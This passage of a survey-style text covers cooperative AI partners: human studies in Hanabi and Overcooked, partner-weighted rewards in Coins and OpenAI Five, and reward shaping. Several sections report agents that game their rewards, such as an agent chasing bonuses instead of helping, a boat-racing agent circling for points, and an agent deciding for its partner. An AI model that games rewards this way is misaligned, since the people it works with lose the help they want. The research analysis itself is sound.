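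In the example of the contested resource, an agent that had trained with a thousand different partners would better estimate what the person could do with it. It might correctly predict a gain of 1.5 points for a beginner and 2.8 for an expert. Both are below 3, so it would still take the resource from either.

Strouse and colleagues warned of this limit. Fictitious Co-Play needs a known, fixed reward and does not infer what people prefer, so it could produce poor partners where the reward poorly matches how people approach the task. The spoiled tomato soups are an example. When Yu and colleagues applied Fictitious Co-Play to that kitchen, every training partner had learned to make only onion soup because it was the faster way to score. The final agent had therefore trained with partners that varied in habits and skill, but with none that favoured tomatoes.

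Their remedy was to give training partners hidden preferences of their own. They listed events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and gave each partner a private reward:

$$R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_m\phi_m$$

Each $\phi$ records whether one kind of event has happened, and each *w* is a randomly chosen number that sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. About half of the final training partners had such preferences, and the rest pursued the game's score. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the resulting agent averaged 277.9 points, compared with 15.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 60 people, participants who were free to play as they liked found it more helpful than the other agents. It spoiled fewer tomato soups and was the only agent that helped to fill a pot with tomatoes. When people preferred onions, it scored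 about as well as the others.

This comes close to teaching an agent to respect what its partner wants, but the agent's own reward is still the game's score. It helps with the tomato soup because, once its partner has started filling the pot with tomatoes, finishing that soup is the best way left to score. It has learned to take its partner's preferences into account, but it will go along with them only when that helps it score. If it could score higher by reaching the pot first and filling it with onions, the reward would favour doing so, even if the agent had correctly predicted that its partner wanted tomatoes.

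Agents that adapt well can also sideline their partners. When the NestRL agent played with adaptive programs that could make every salad, it committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80 percent of games, and the partner then usually made the same one. This is good coordination if all that matters is finishing a salad. But if the partner had been a person who cared which salad they made, the agent would often have decided for them. Its designers leave the study of partners with hidden goals to future work.

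## What people want from an AI teammate, and how weakly the score predicts it

Studies that look at the team score separately find that it affects how people rate an AI partner, but often explains little of the rating. In one study, people preferred the higher-scoring Fictitious Co-Play agent, but it also seemed to get stuck less, so the study doesn't show what they were responding to. If the score were all that mattered to people, designers could keep it as the reward and concentrate on training better agents.

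### Two partners with similar scores

Much of this work uses *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards numbered 1 to 5 in order. A perfect game scores 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding earns a token back, and three wrongly played cards end the game. Players can communicate only through hints, so they have to work out why their partner gave each one.

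*Hanabi* is a common-payoff game, so if people still dislike a partner, competition for points can't be the reason.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents in games with 29 people. *Other-Play* was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to prevent private signals between training partners. *SmartBot* followed rules written by a programmer. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained in an account by their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that "generally we'll like something better if we do well."

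The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant called SmartBot dumb but workable, and another said Other-Play's bad moves had given them a headache. Opinions split only on which agent took more mental effort, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play less tiring because they had given up on it.

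Three people scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. People may not have given the agent credit for good results. When the score was higher, they rated the team's performance slightly higher, but not the agent's.

The 19 players who rated themselves as experts gave Other-Play much lower marks than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves follow unfamiliar conventions. Some versions of Other-Play, for example, use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a new partner would be unlikely to guess.

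In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play *Hanabi* with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the person 4.1 for cooperativeness, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, so its low rating may reflect poor play with unfamiliar partners. The study also used only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show whether people dislike learned agents in general.

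### Which measures went with a good rating

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested eight *Hanabi* agents with 241 people. Each person played one practice game and three more games with each of two agents, and rated each agent's teamwork from 0 to 35. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about the score.

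The researchers had also made the agents play with one another and measured how they behaved. They then calculated how closely each measure went with people's ratings. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, so they did the calculation with and without it:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
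| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action depends on the other's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |

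Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for. With the random agent excluded, the score with the human partner accounts for about 4 percent of the variation and the best measure in the table for about 11 percent, so none of the measures the researchers tried was a strong predictor.

The study also showed that people can like learned agents. They gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by *off-belief learning*, a method that discourages private conventions. In the method's simplest form, the agent bases its play only on the information in the game, not on guesses about what its partner's moves might secretly mean. The two agents that scored highest with unfamiliar AI partners, one of which was a version of Other-Play, got low ratings from people, so developers should be wary of using such scores in place of tests with people.

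SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say this agrees with the 2021 result, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for SmartBot in that study. The mix of participants may explain the difference, because novices had also rated the two agents about equally in 2021.

People reacted badly to moves that looked like obvious mistakes. They could press a button to flag any move by their partner that seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the plays they flagged, the agent should have known the card was unplayable. In 13 percent of the discards they flagged, it should have known the card was playable. The agents rarely made such moves when they played among themselves.

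The researchers also estimated that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often is associated with a teamwork rating 9 points lower. But apart from the random agent, no agent in the study made this mistake more than about 0.5 percent of the time, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. It is also a correlation, which doesn't show that these discards caused the lower ratings.

### Letting people set the partner's behaviour

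What people want from a partner may depend on the person and the moment, so a designer could let them choose. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained *Overcooked* agents with adjustable settings. Like the training partners with hidden preferences that Yu and colleagues used, the agent gets extra reward for particular actions. Here, however, the preferences belong to the agent that will play with people, and it can observe them:

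$$r = R + \omega_1\psi_1 + \omega_2\psi_2 + \omega_3\psi_3$$

*R* is the shared reward of 1 for each dish delivered. Each $\psi$ is 1 when the agent itself performs a certain action (delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot or putting soup on a plate) and 0 otherwise. Each $\omega$ is a weight that changes at random between training games. Because the agent observes the weights, it learns a different way of playing for each combination. A person can later set a weight to 1 to encourage an action, −1 to discourage it, or 0 to leave it neutral.

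Suppose a dish is ready and either player could deliver it. With the delivery weight at 0, the agent receives only the shared score, which is 1 whoever delivers the dish. At −1, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering the dish itself and 1 if the person does. By setting the weight below or above 0, the person decides whose delivery earns the agent more.

McDonald and Gonzalez first set the adjustable agent's weights to 0, hid the controls, and tested whether it was a good partner. In five kitchens, 59 people compared it with a self-play agent. In four kitchens, people delivered more dishes with the adjustable agent and most preferred it. In the fifth, where neither player could work alone, it had neither advantage. Preference followed the score in this experiment, so people don't ignore results when one partner is clearly more effective.

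The second experiment tested the controls with 116 people, who earned a bonus for each dish. They played with three versions of the agent. In one, they chose how much the agent should deliver dishes or put onions in pots. In another, they could see its settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. People rated the agent after each round on a 21-point scale.

At a given score, people rated the agent they could control about 1.4 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, and 1.6 steps more effective. Showing people settings they couldn't change made the agent seem 1.8 steps more predictable, but had no significant effect on enjoyment or perceived effectiveness. People also cared more about whether the agent followed its settings when they had chosen those settings.

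Each extra dish also raised enjoyment by about 1.2 steps, roughly as much as having control did. The effect of the score is much clearer here than in *Hanabi*, where people may find it harder to tell whether a good result was due to their partner.

When people chose a partner for a final round, they most often picked the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability. But people may also have wanted to keep one task for themselves, or may not have found the best settings after only three rounds with the controls.

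### Too much help

A partner can be competent and easy to understand and still leave the person with too little to do. In *Sarah and Sally*, Černý (2015) built a puzzle game to find out whether players would enjoy a competent sidekick. The player controls Sarah, who is small enough to reach places Sally can't, and the computer controls Sally, who can lift Sarah into the air. They have to cooperate to finish a level. Before each move, the program searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and it doesn't learn.

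The penalties Černý chose determined how much Sally left for the player to do. Černý first set a high penalty for switching between characters, expecting players to find frequent switches annoying. Sally then carried out long chains of actions on her own, such as walking far to fetch a key that was close to Sarah. The best results came from removing the switching penalty and penalising turns in which a character did nothing. If the penalty for idle turns was too high, Sally made pointless moves, and if it was too low, she could seem lazy or leave the player feeling unnecessary.

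In an online test with 28 players, people controlled both characters in one level and played with a computer-controlled Sally in the others. In 38 of 41 responses they agreed that she was helpful, and in 32 of 39 that she was likeable. But they agreed that they had fun in 19 of 20 responses about controlling both characters, compared with 35 of 42 about playing with Sally, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Černý asked directly whether controlling both characters felt better than playing with Sally, players disagreed in 11 of 20 responses.

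These results show that players can like an assistant and appreciate its help, but they don't show that the help makes the game more fun. Černý suspects that Sally made the puzzles too easy and took away some of the player's sense of achievement. One player complained about having to wait to learn what Sally needed, and another would have preferred to discover mistakes without being told at once. The sample was small, and 17 of the 28 players were game developers or AI researchers.

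Game companies have reached similar views from experience, though they publish less evidence. In June 2026, the South Korean company Krafton ran a two-week public test of *PUBG Ally*, an AI partner for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. GamesBeat's *Krafton launches beta for AI ally in new PUBG arcade mode* describes a mode in which a player and an AI character called Ella play as a team of two and discuss where to go, what to collect and how to fight. According to NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology, the partner uses a small language model (2 billion parameters) to interpret the situation and reply.

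The head of Krafton's game AI research told reporters in July that users dislike AI bots that play too well (Kwak 2026, *Krafton: "Users Dislike AI Bots That Are Too Good"*, news article in Korean). The company aimed to make a humanlike character that people would want as a partner, rather than one so good that it beats them. Two weeks later, Krafton's chief executive told investors that players had responded well to the partner's quality and how fun it was (Moon 2026, *Krafton: "PUBG Ally Received a Positive Response"*, in Korean).

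Both statements are the company's own claims, made without figures, and the second came from an executive speaking to investors about a possible product. The remark about bots also seems to cover opponents, and people dislike an opponent that always wins for different reasons than they dislike a teammate that leaves them nothing to do. The statements are evidence that one developer believes its customers want something other than the strongest possible player, but they don't show that Krafton trained Ella to maximise a game score.

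### From a good rating to a reward

Siu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually include measures like those from *Hanabi* in the reward, alongside the score. These measures are attractive because a program can calculate them without asking people anything. But a measure that correlates with good ratings across eight existing agents may stop predicting them once an agent trains to maximise it.

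In the *Hanabi* results, for example, among the seven agents that didn't play at random, those with more varied actions got better ratings. But the random agent had the most varied actions and the worst rating. Rewarding variety too strongly would push an agent towards random play.

An agent trained to maximise coordination could similarly exceed the range that people liked. Coordination, measured by how closely one player's action depends on the other's, was 0.02 for the random agent, between 0.16 and 0.33 for the popular off-belief agents, and 0.36 and 0.44 for the two unpopular agents that did best with unfamiliar AI partners.

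With all eight agents included, the correlations even make it seem better to play cards that the agent knows are unplayable. This is probably because the random agent lost its games so early that it had few chances to make this mistake. A developer who based a reward on this correlation would encourage the agent to make moves that people marked as questionable.

Siu and colleagues suggest training a cooperative agent to avoid moves that look like errors, or explaining those moves to the person in advance. Penalising such moves might help keep the person's trust, but it could also make the agent give up some good ones. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that commentators took for an error and later recognised as brilliant. Explaining the moves, if it works, would raise ratings without changing how the agent plays, which means that ratings partly measure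 how well people understand a partner.

The partner people prefer isn't always the one that helps them most. If the participant who scored 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot mainly wanted a high score, Other-Play was the better helper, despite the strong preference for SmartBot. SmartBot was better if they mainly wanted a game they could follow, and the rating alone doesn't show which goal they had. Participants also gave their ratings after short sessions, so these studies can't show whether a person would learn more from a partner or still like it after a month.

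The participants were mostly students, online workers and people who chose to play the game. One of the *Hanabi* researchers expects experts in jobs such as missile defence to distrust unfamiliar behaviour, as expert players did. That is plausible, but people may tolerate a confusing partner more readily when the result matters more than the experience. Even within *Hanabi*, the correlations were so weak that Siu and colleagues doubted any single reward would suit human partners in general. For now, such measures are safer as tests of a finished agent than as training rewards, because an agent can't learn to exploit a test it never trains on.

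## Giving the agent a share of its partner's reward

Most games already count each player's points, so a designer can reward an agent for its partner's success without having to measure trust or teamwork. The simplest way is to add part of the partner's reward to the agent's own:

$$r_{\text{agent}} = r_{\text{own}} + w \, r_{\text{partner}}$$

The number *w* is the *partner weight*. At 0, the agent counts only its own points. At 1, it counts its partner's points as much as its own, so it maximises the pair's total. Below 0, its reward rises when its partner loses points.

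### When an agent stops taking its partner's coins

The two-player game *Coins* shows how large the weight has to be. The players have different colours and move around a small room, where coins in both colours appear at random. Under the standard rules, which McKee, Bai and Fiske describe in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), a player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking such a coin therefore lowers the pair's total by 1, even though the taker gains, so the pair does best when each player takes only coins in its own colour.

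An agent that takes its partner's coin receives 1 − 2*w*. If nobody would otherwise have taken the coin, leaving it gives the agent 0, so the agent does better to leave it once *w* exceeds 1/2. If the partner would otherwise have collected it, leaving it gives the agent *w*, because the partner gains a point. The agent then refrains when *w* > 1 − 2*w*, which means once *w* exceeds 1/3. More generally, if the partner would have collected the coin with probability *p*, the agent refrains when

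$$w > \frac{1}{2+p}$$

With a weight of 0.4, for example, the agent leaves the coin only if it predicts that its partner is more likely than not to collect it. If it wrongly predicts that the partner probably won't, it takes the coin even though its reward includes the partner's points.

The weight, *w*, can also be too large. When the partner takes a coin in the agent's colour, the partner gains 1 and the agent loses 2, so the agent's total reward is *w* − 2. If the agent takes the coin instead, its reward is 1. When *w* is above 3, the agent therefore gets more reward by leaving its own coins for its partner, even though the pair then loses 1 point per coin instead of gaining 1.

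### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI shared rewards on a much larger scale in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of *Dota 2* in April 2019. In this game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each hero on its team with a copy of the same neural network.

As Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the heroes received rewards for intermediate results as well as for winning. A hero earned reward for the gold it gained and lost 1 when it died, while a win gave 5 to every hero on the team. A setting called *team spirit*, written $\tau$, determined how much of this the heroes shared:

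$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward that hero *i* earned and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over all five heroes. At 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1, all five receive the average.

The same formula works for two players in *Coins*. Taking the partner's coin gives the agent 1 and its partner −2, so the average is −1/2, and the agent receives

$$(1-\tau)\cdot 1 + \tau\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\tau$$

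With two players, an action that gains the agent 1 and costs its partner 2 earns a negative reward once team spirit exceeds 2/3. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 1/2, because a team spirit of $\tau$ between two players equals a partner weight of $\tau/(2-\tau)$. In a team of five, an action that gains one hero 1 and costs one teammate 2 lowers the team's average by only 1/5, so the hero would still gain from it until team spirit reached 5/6.

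Berner and colleagues started team spirit at 0.3 but aimed for 1, since the heroes win or lose together. Sharing makes credit assignment harder, because a hero gets less reward for its own good attack and some reward when a teammate does well. The table shows how quickly this effect grows as team spirit rises. Its last column assumes that the heroes' individual rewards vary independently and by the same amount, which is only roughly true in a game with team fights.

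| Team spirit | Share of its own reward a hero keeps | Share that goes to each teammate | Variation in a hero's reward due to teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |

In short training runs, heroes with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to work best late in training but didn't test this. They raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 during the original ten-month run. A second run, which only went up to 0.8, produced a system that won over 98 percent of its games against the original, so very strong play didn't require complete sharing.

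The reward also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so the design rewarded agents both for helping their teammates and for competing against their opponents.

The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, but at the event where they beat the champions, they also played on teams with people. OpenAI (2019) had assumed that this would need dedicated training and was very surprised at how well it worked. Its testers reported that they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun. Sheever, a *Dota 2* commentator who took part, said of one of the heroes, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point."

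Full sharing reduces the penalty for such a sacrifice. Without sharing, a hero's reward falls by 1 when it dies and doesn't change when a teammate dies. With a team spirit of 1, its reward falls by 0.2 for either death, so it has a reason to die in a teammate's place if the teammate's survival is even slightly more useful to the team.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the agents also communicated parts of their plans to their human teammates during the cooperative game. The researchers trained small networks to read a hero's internal state and predict, for example, which building it would attack within the next minute.

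This is weak evidence that sharing rewards makes agents better partners for people. The favourable reports came from OpenAI's own testers, and OpenAI did not compare these agents with agents trained to share less reward. The 7,257 public games that Berner and colleagues analyse were all competitive. People may simply have enjoyed having very strong teammates, and being told the agents' plans may have helped as much as the reward did.

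### From a weight to an angle

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how a person weighs their own results against other people's. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes four types of people. Some care only about their own success. Competitive people try to maximise the difference between their own result and others', prosocial people try to maximise the group's total, and altruistic people try to maximise the benefit to others.

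These orientations can be expressed as an angle $\theta$ on a graph with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and its partner's on the vertical axis. The agent then maximises

$$r_{\text{agent}} = r_{\text{own}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{partner}}\sin\theta$$

An angle $\theta$ between −90 and 90 degrees is equivalent to a partner weight of $w = \tan\theta$. The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 in *Coins* correspond to about 18 and 27 degrees.

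| Orientation | Angle | Partner weight | Reward for taking the partner's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1 | 2.12 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1 | −0.71 |
| Altruistic | 90° | own reward does not count | −2 |

McKee, Bai and Fiske used this formula for their *Coins* agents. An earlier method, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues introduced in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), treats the angle as a target for how rewards should be split:

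$$r_{\text{agent}} = r_{\text{own}} - \beta\,\left|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{actual}}\right|, \qquad \theta_{\text{actual}} = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{r_{\text{own}}}\right)$$

The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty when the actual split differs from the target, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The two methods can give an agent opposite incentives. Suppose an agent with a target of 45 degrees has earned 1 point while the others have averaged 3. The actual angle is about 72 degrees, 27 above the target, and another point for the others would increase the penalty, so the agent has a reason to keep them from scoring. With a fixed partner weight of 1, another point for the others would always raise the agent's reward. The angle also doesn't measure how much anyone earns, so one point each and ten points each both give 45 degrees.

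McKee and colleagues tested targets on *Cleanup* and on *HarvestPatch*, a version of *Harvest*. They trained populations of 30 agents, who played in groups of five. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward per group:

| Targets in the population | *HarvestPatch* | *Cleanup* |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
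| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Aiming for an even split barely helped, and in *Cleanup* it did almost nothing, perhaps because a group can split its rewards evenly while earning very little. Altruistic targets raised the total considerably, but a small share of the agents got most of the reward. When all agents have the same generous reward, some may stop collecting for themselves and do the unrewarded work regardless of who they are playing with. Varied targets did much better than uniform ones in *Cleanup* but worse in *HarvestPatch*. Results differed a lot between runs, so the exact totals matter less than the pattern.

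### How people judged the agents in Coins

For their experiments with people, McKee, Bai and Fiske trained a selfish agent at 0 degrees and a prosocial one at 45 degrees, each by self-play. The selfish agent quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid its partner's colour. The pair's total score stayed around zero, the result expected if the two agents took equal numbers of coins in each colour. The prosocial agent learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but it learned to avoid its partner's colour, and the pair's total rose markedly.

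The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. This let them test separately how people respond to an agent's skill and to its treatment of its partner. A total of 501 people took part in three studies.

In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute games, three with each of the four agents, and earned 10 cents per point. After each game they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people, but added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third study, 301 people each played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone.

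The prosocial agents seemed much warmer, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the first study, compared with 0.75 for the selfish agents. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones in the first two studies. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one.

A clumsy competitor does less damage, which probably explains part of this preference, but not all of it. In both studies, among agents that seemed equally warm, people tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent, even when McKee and colleagues accounted for the person's score. Perceived competence had no significant effect on people's choice in the third study, so people may not dislike competence in general. Still, a developer who makes a selfish agent more skilled without changing its reward may well make it a less welcome partner.

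People did care about their scores, but their impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better:

| Study | Variation explained by score | Variation explained by perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 44% |
| Second | 21% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 24% |

The statistical models behind these percentages aren't directly comparable between the third study and the first two, but within each study the impressions did better. The third study is particularly useful because people's choices determined whether they actually played with the agent again.

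Some participants were furious with the selfish agents. One wrote, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." The prosocial agents made some people feel guilty about taking the agent's coins. A partner weight changes only the agent's reward, so the person can still gain by taking whatever the agent leaves unprotected. An agent that never responds to this may be pleasant to play with, but the pair can still end up with a low combined score.

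### When both players give way

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that two generous players are not better than one. The study recorded 3,456 interactions between 96 people in a simple traffic game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed.

Each player started with 50 points and lost some while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained another 50. In a collision, both lost all their points, and the driver received a penalty of 100 and the pedestrian 150. The pair therefore scored highest if one player let the other go first and both changed speed as little as possible.

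Yang and colleagues calculated a social value angle for each player from moment to moment. The angle describes how the player moved and is not a setting in anyone's reward. It compares the player's own progress and current speed with the other player's progress, so a player who speeds ahead has a low angle and one who holds back has a high angle. The two angles add up to less than 90 degrees when both players race and more than 90 when both yield.

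In the highest-scoring interactions, the sum quickly settled near 90 degrees, as one player went ahead and the other gave way. In collisions, it stayed below 90. In the lowest-scoring interactions without a collision, the sum kept swinging. Both players wasted points by speeding up to compete for the crossing, then both slowing down to give way, before one finally crossed.

Moving faster lowers a player's angle, so the link between collisions and low angles is partly a result of how the angle is measured. The hesitant interactions are more informative, but they include some racing, so they don't show what happens when two players yield from the start.

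An agent with a partner weight above 1 values its partner's 50-point bonus more than its own, so it would rather go second. Two such agents would each wait for the other. If both weights are below 1, both agents would rather go first. They agree on the order only if one weight is above 1 and the other is below 1, which means one angle is above 45 degrees and the other is below.

Two agents at exactly 45 degrees also have angles that add up to 90, but neither has a reason to prefer going first or second, so they need some other way to decide. Yang and colleagues found that people tended to let the player with the better starting position or speed go first. When the researchers paired copies of the same program, those with a rule based on such advantages did better than those without one, because the rule let the copies take different roles.

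The researchers also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, with programs that imitated people and language models as the other player. One agent's reward was based on its own score. The other's reward also included the expected total for both players, a penalty when the outcome remained uncertain for too long, and a penalty for any difference between the sum of the angles and 90 degrees:

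$$0.02 \times \frac{\left|\theta_{\text{agent}} + \theta_{\text{partner}} - 90^\circ\right|}{90^\circ}$$

| Measure at the end of training | Reward based on own score | Reward with social terms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of a collision | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
| Sum of the two angles | 75° | 90° |

In a tournament with eight other programs, the agent with the social terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score for both players. The agent trained on its own score also had a fairly high individual score, but its combined score was notably lower.

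The agent predictably reached 90 degrees, since its reward penalised any other angle. The reduction in collisions is more useful, but the angle may not have caused it, because the researchers also doubled that agent's penalty for a likely collision. Neither agent played with people.

The study's best-known result, in games with 24 people, came from a different kind of agent. Yang and colleagues put their findings about human behaviour into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. Pairs of a person and this network scored nearly four times as much as pairs with a network copied from the model without those instructions, 12 percent more than pairs with an agent whose instructions put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first, and 43 percent more than two people playing together.

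This shows that an agent can do better by knowing when to yield than by always being cautious. It doesn't show that a partner weight would produce the same skill, because the language model worked from written instructions and received no reward for its partner's points.

### Choosing the weight and what it counts

No single weight suits every game. In *Coins*, a weight just above 1/2 is enough to stop an agent taking a coin that nobody else would collect. In the earlier example from *Gathering*, the tagger gained as much as its rival lost, so it would still benefit from attacking at any weight below 1.

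*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) compares games by their *self-interest level*. Each player keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share players can keep while still preferring to cooperate. For *n* players it lies between 1/*n* and 1, and a higher level means they need to give away less of their reward. For two players, *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s*, so the threshold of *w* = 1/2 in *Coins* corresponds to *s* = 2/3. The *Gathering* example corresponds to *s* = 1/2, the lowest possible level for two players.

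*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games played over many steps. Some games have more than one threshold. In one example, players who share a moderate part of their rewards contribute some of what they could, and they contribute everything only if they share more. These calculations assume that all players exchange rewards, but a designer who pairs an agent with a person can change only the agent's rewards.

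A small adjustment to the scoring can change the threshold. The second version of *Coins* adds 2 points to both players' scores whenever a coin is collected, so taking the partner's coin gives the agent 3 and the partner 0. If nobody would otherwise collect the coin, leaving it gives both players 0, and no partner weight would make the agent leave it. If the partner would collect it, leaving it gives the partner 3 and the agent 2. The agent then leaves the coin when 2 + 3*w* exceeds 3, so the weight must again be above 1/3. A designer who added the points only to avoid negative scores could change what the agent learns.

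For now, developers often have to find the setting by trial and error. McKee and colleagues tried several penalty sizes for their split targets and found that 0.2 worked best in *HarvestPatch* and 0.1 in *Cleanup*. Such a search would be slower and more expensive with people, and the best setting might differ from person to person.

A higher weight also makes credit assignment noisier, as team spirit did in OpenAI Five. Gao and colleagues had trouble when they added people's rewards directly to the agent's in *Honor of Kings*. OpenAI's gradual increase in team spirit reduces the noise early in training, but the final agent still has to learn from rewards that depend on everyone else's actions as well as its own.

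But sharing doesn't always add noise. In OpenAI's second run, training got worse when heroes could buy a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards more variable and that it didn't cause trouble in the original run because team spirit had already reached 1 when they introduced it.

In a common-payoff game, both players already receive the team's score *R*. Adding the partner's reward with weight *w* gives the agent *R* + *wR*, or (1 + *w*)*R*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so an *Overcooked* agent that cooks every soup alone would have no new reason to involve its partner, whatever the weight.

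Where players have separate scores, weighting the partner's score in the agent's reward relies on that score measuring what the partner wants. Someone learning *Dota 2* may want to practise a difficult fight that they will probably lose. An agent penalised for their death has a reason to keep them out of the fight or win it for them, and raising the partner weight strengthens that reason.

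## Bonuses for helpful acts, and how agents exploit them

A partner's score can leave out much of what the partner wants, so a designer may prefer to reward helpful acts directly, for example with a few extra points for passing an onion or stepping out of the way. Researchers call this reward shaping, but they also use that name for *potential-based shaping*, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it gives the agent no reason to help if competing earns more. A bonus for a particular act can give the agent a reason to help, although the agent may then pursue the bonus instead of helping.

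### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when a designer can safely add rewards. The designer gives each state *s* a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

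where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, but it has to pay the gain back when it leaves.

Suppose the potential is 3 while the partner holds an onion and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the agent hands over the onion, it receives 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. If the partner holds the onion for one more step, the agent receives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, and when the partner hands it back, the agent receives 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. After discounting, these rewards add up to 2.7 − 0.27 − 2.43 = 0, so passing the onion back and forth earns nothing.

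The same thing happens over a whole game. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, add up the extra rewards along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_k)-\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_k) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

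In this *telescoping sum*, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains. The agent's return is therefore its original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since the agent can't change the state it starts in, every policy loses the same amount and the best policy is still the best. If the game has an end, the final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise the agent could pass the onion on the last step and keep the bonus.

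Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environments. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. The boat-racing agent's targets were not potential-based either, because the boat gained points each time it circled and never lost any.

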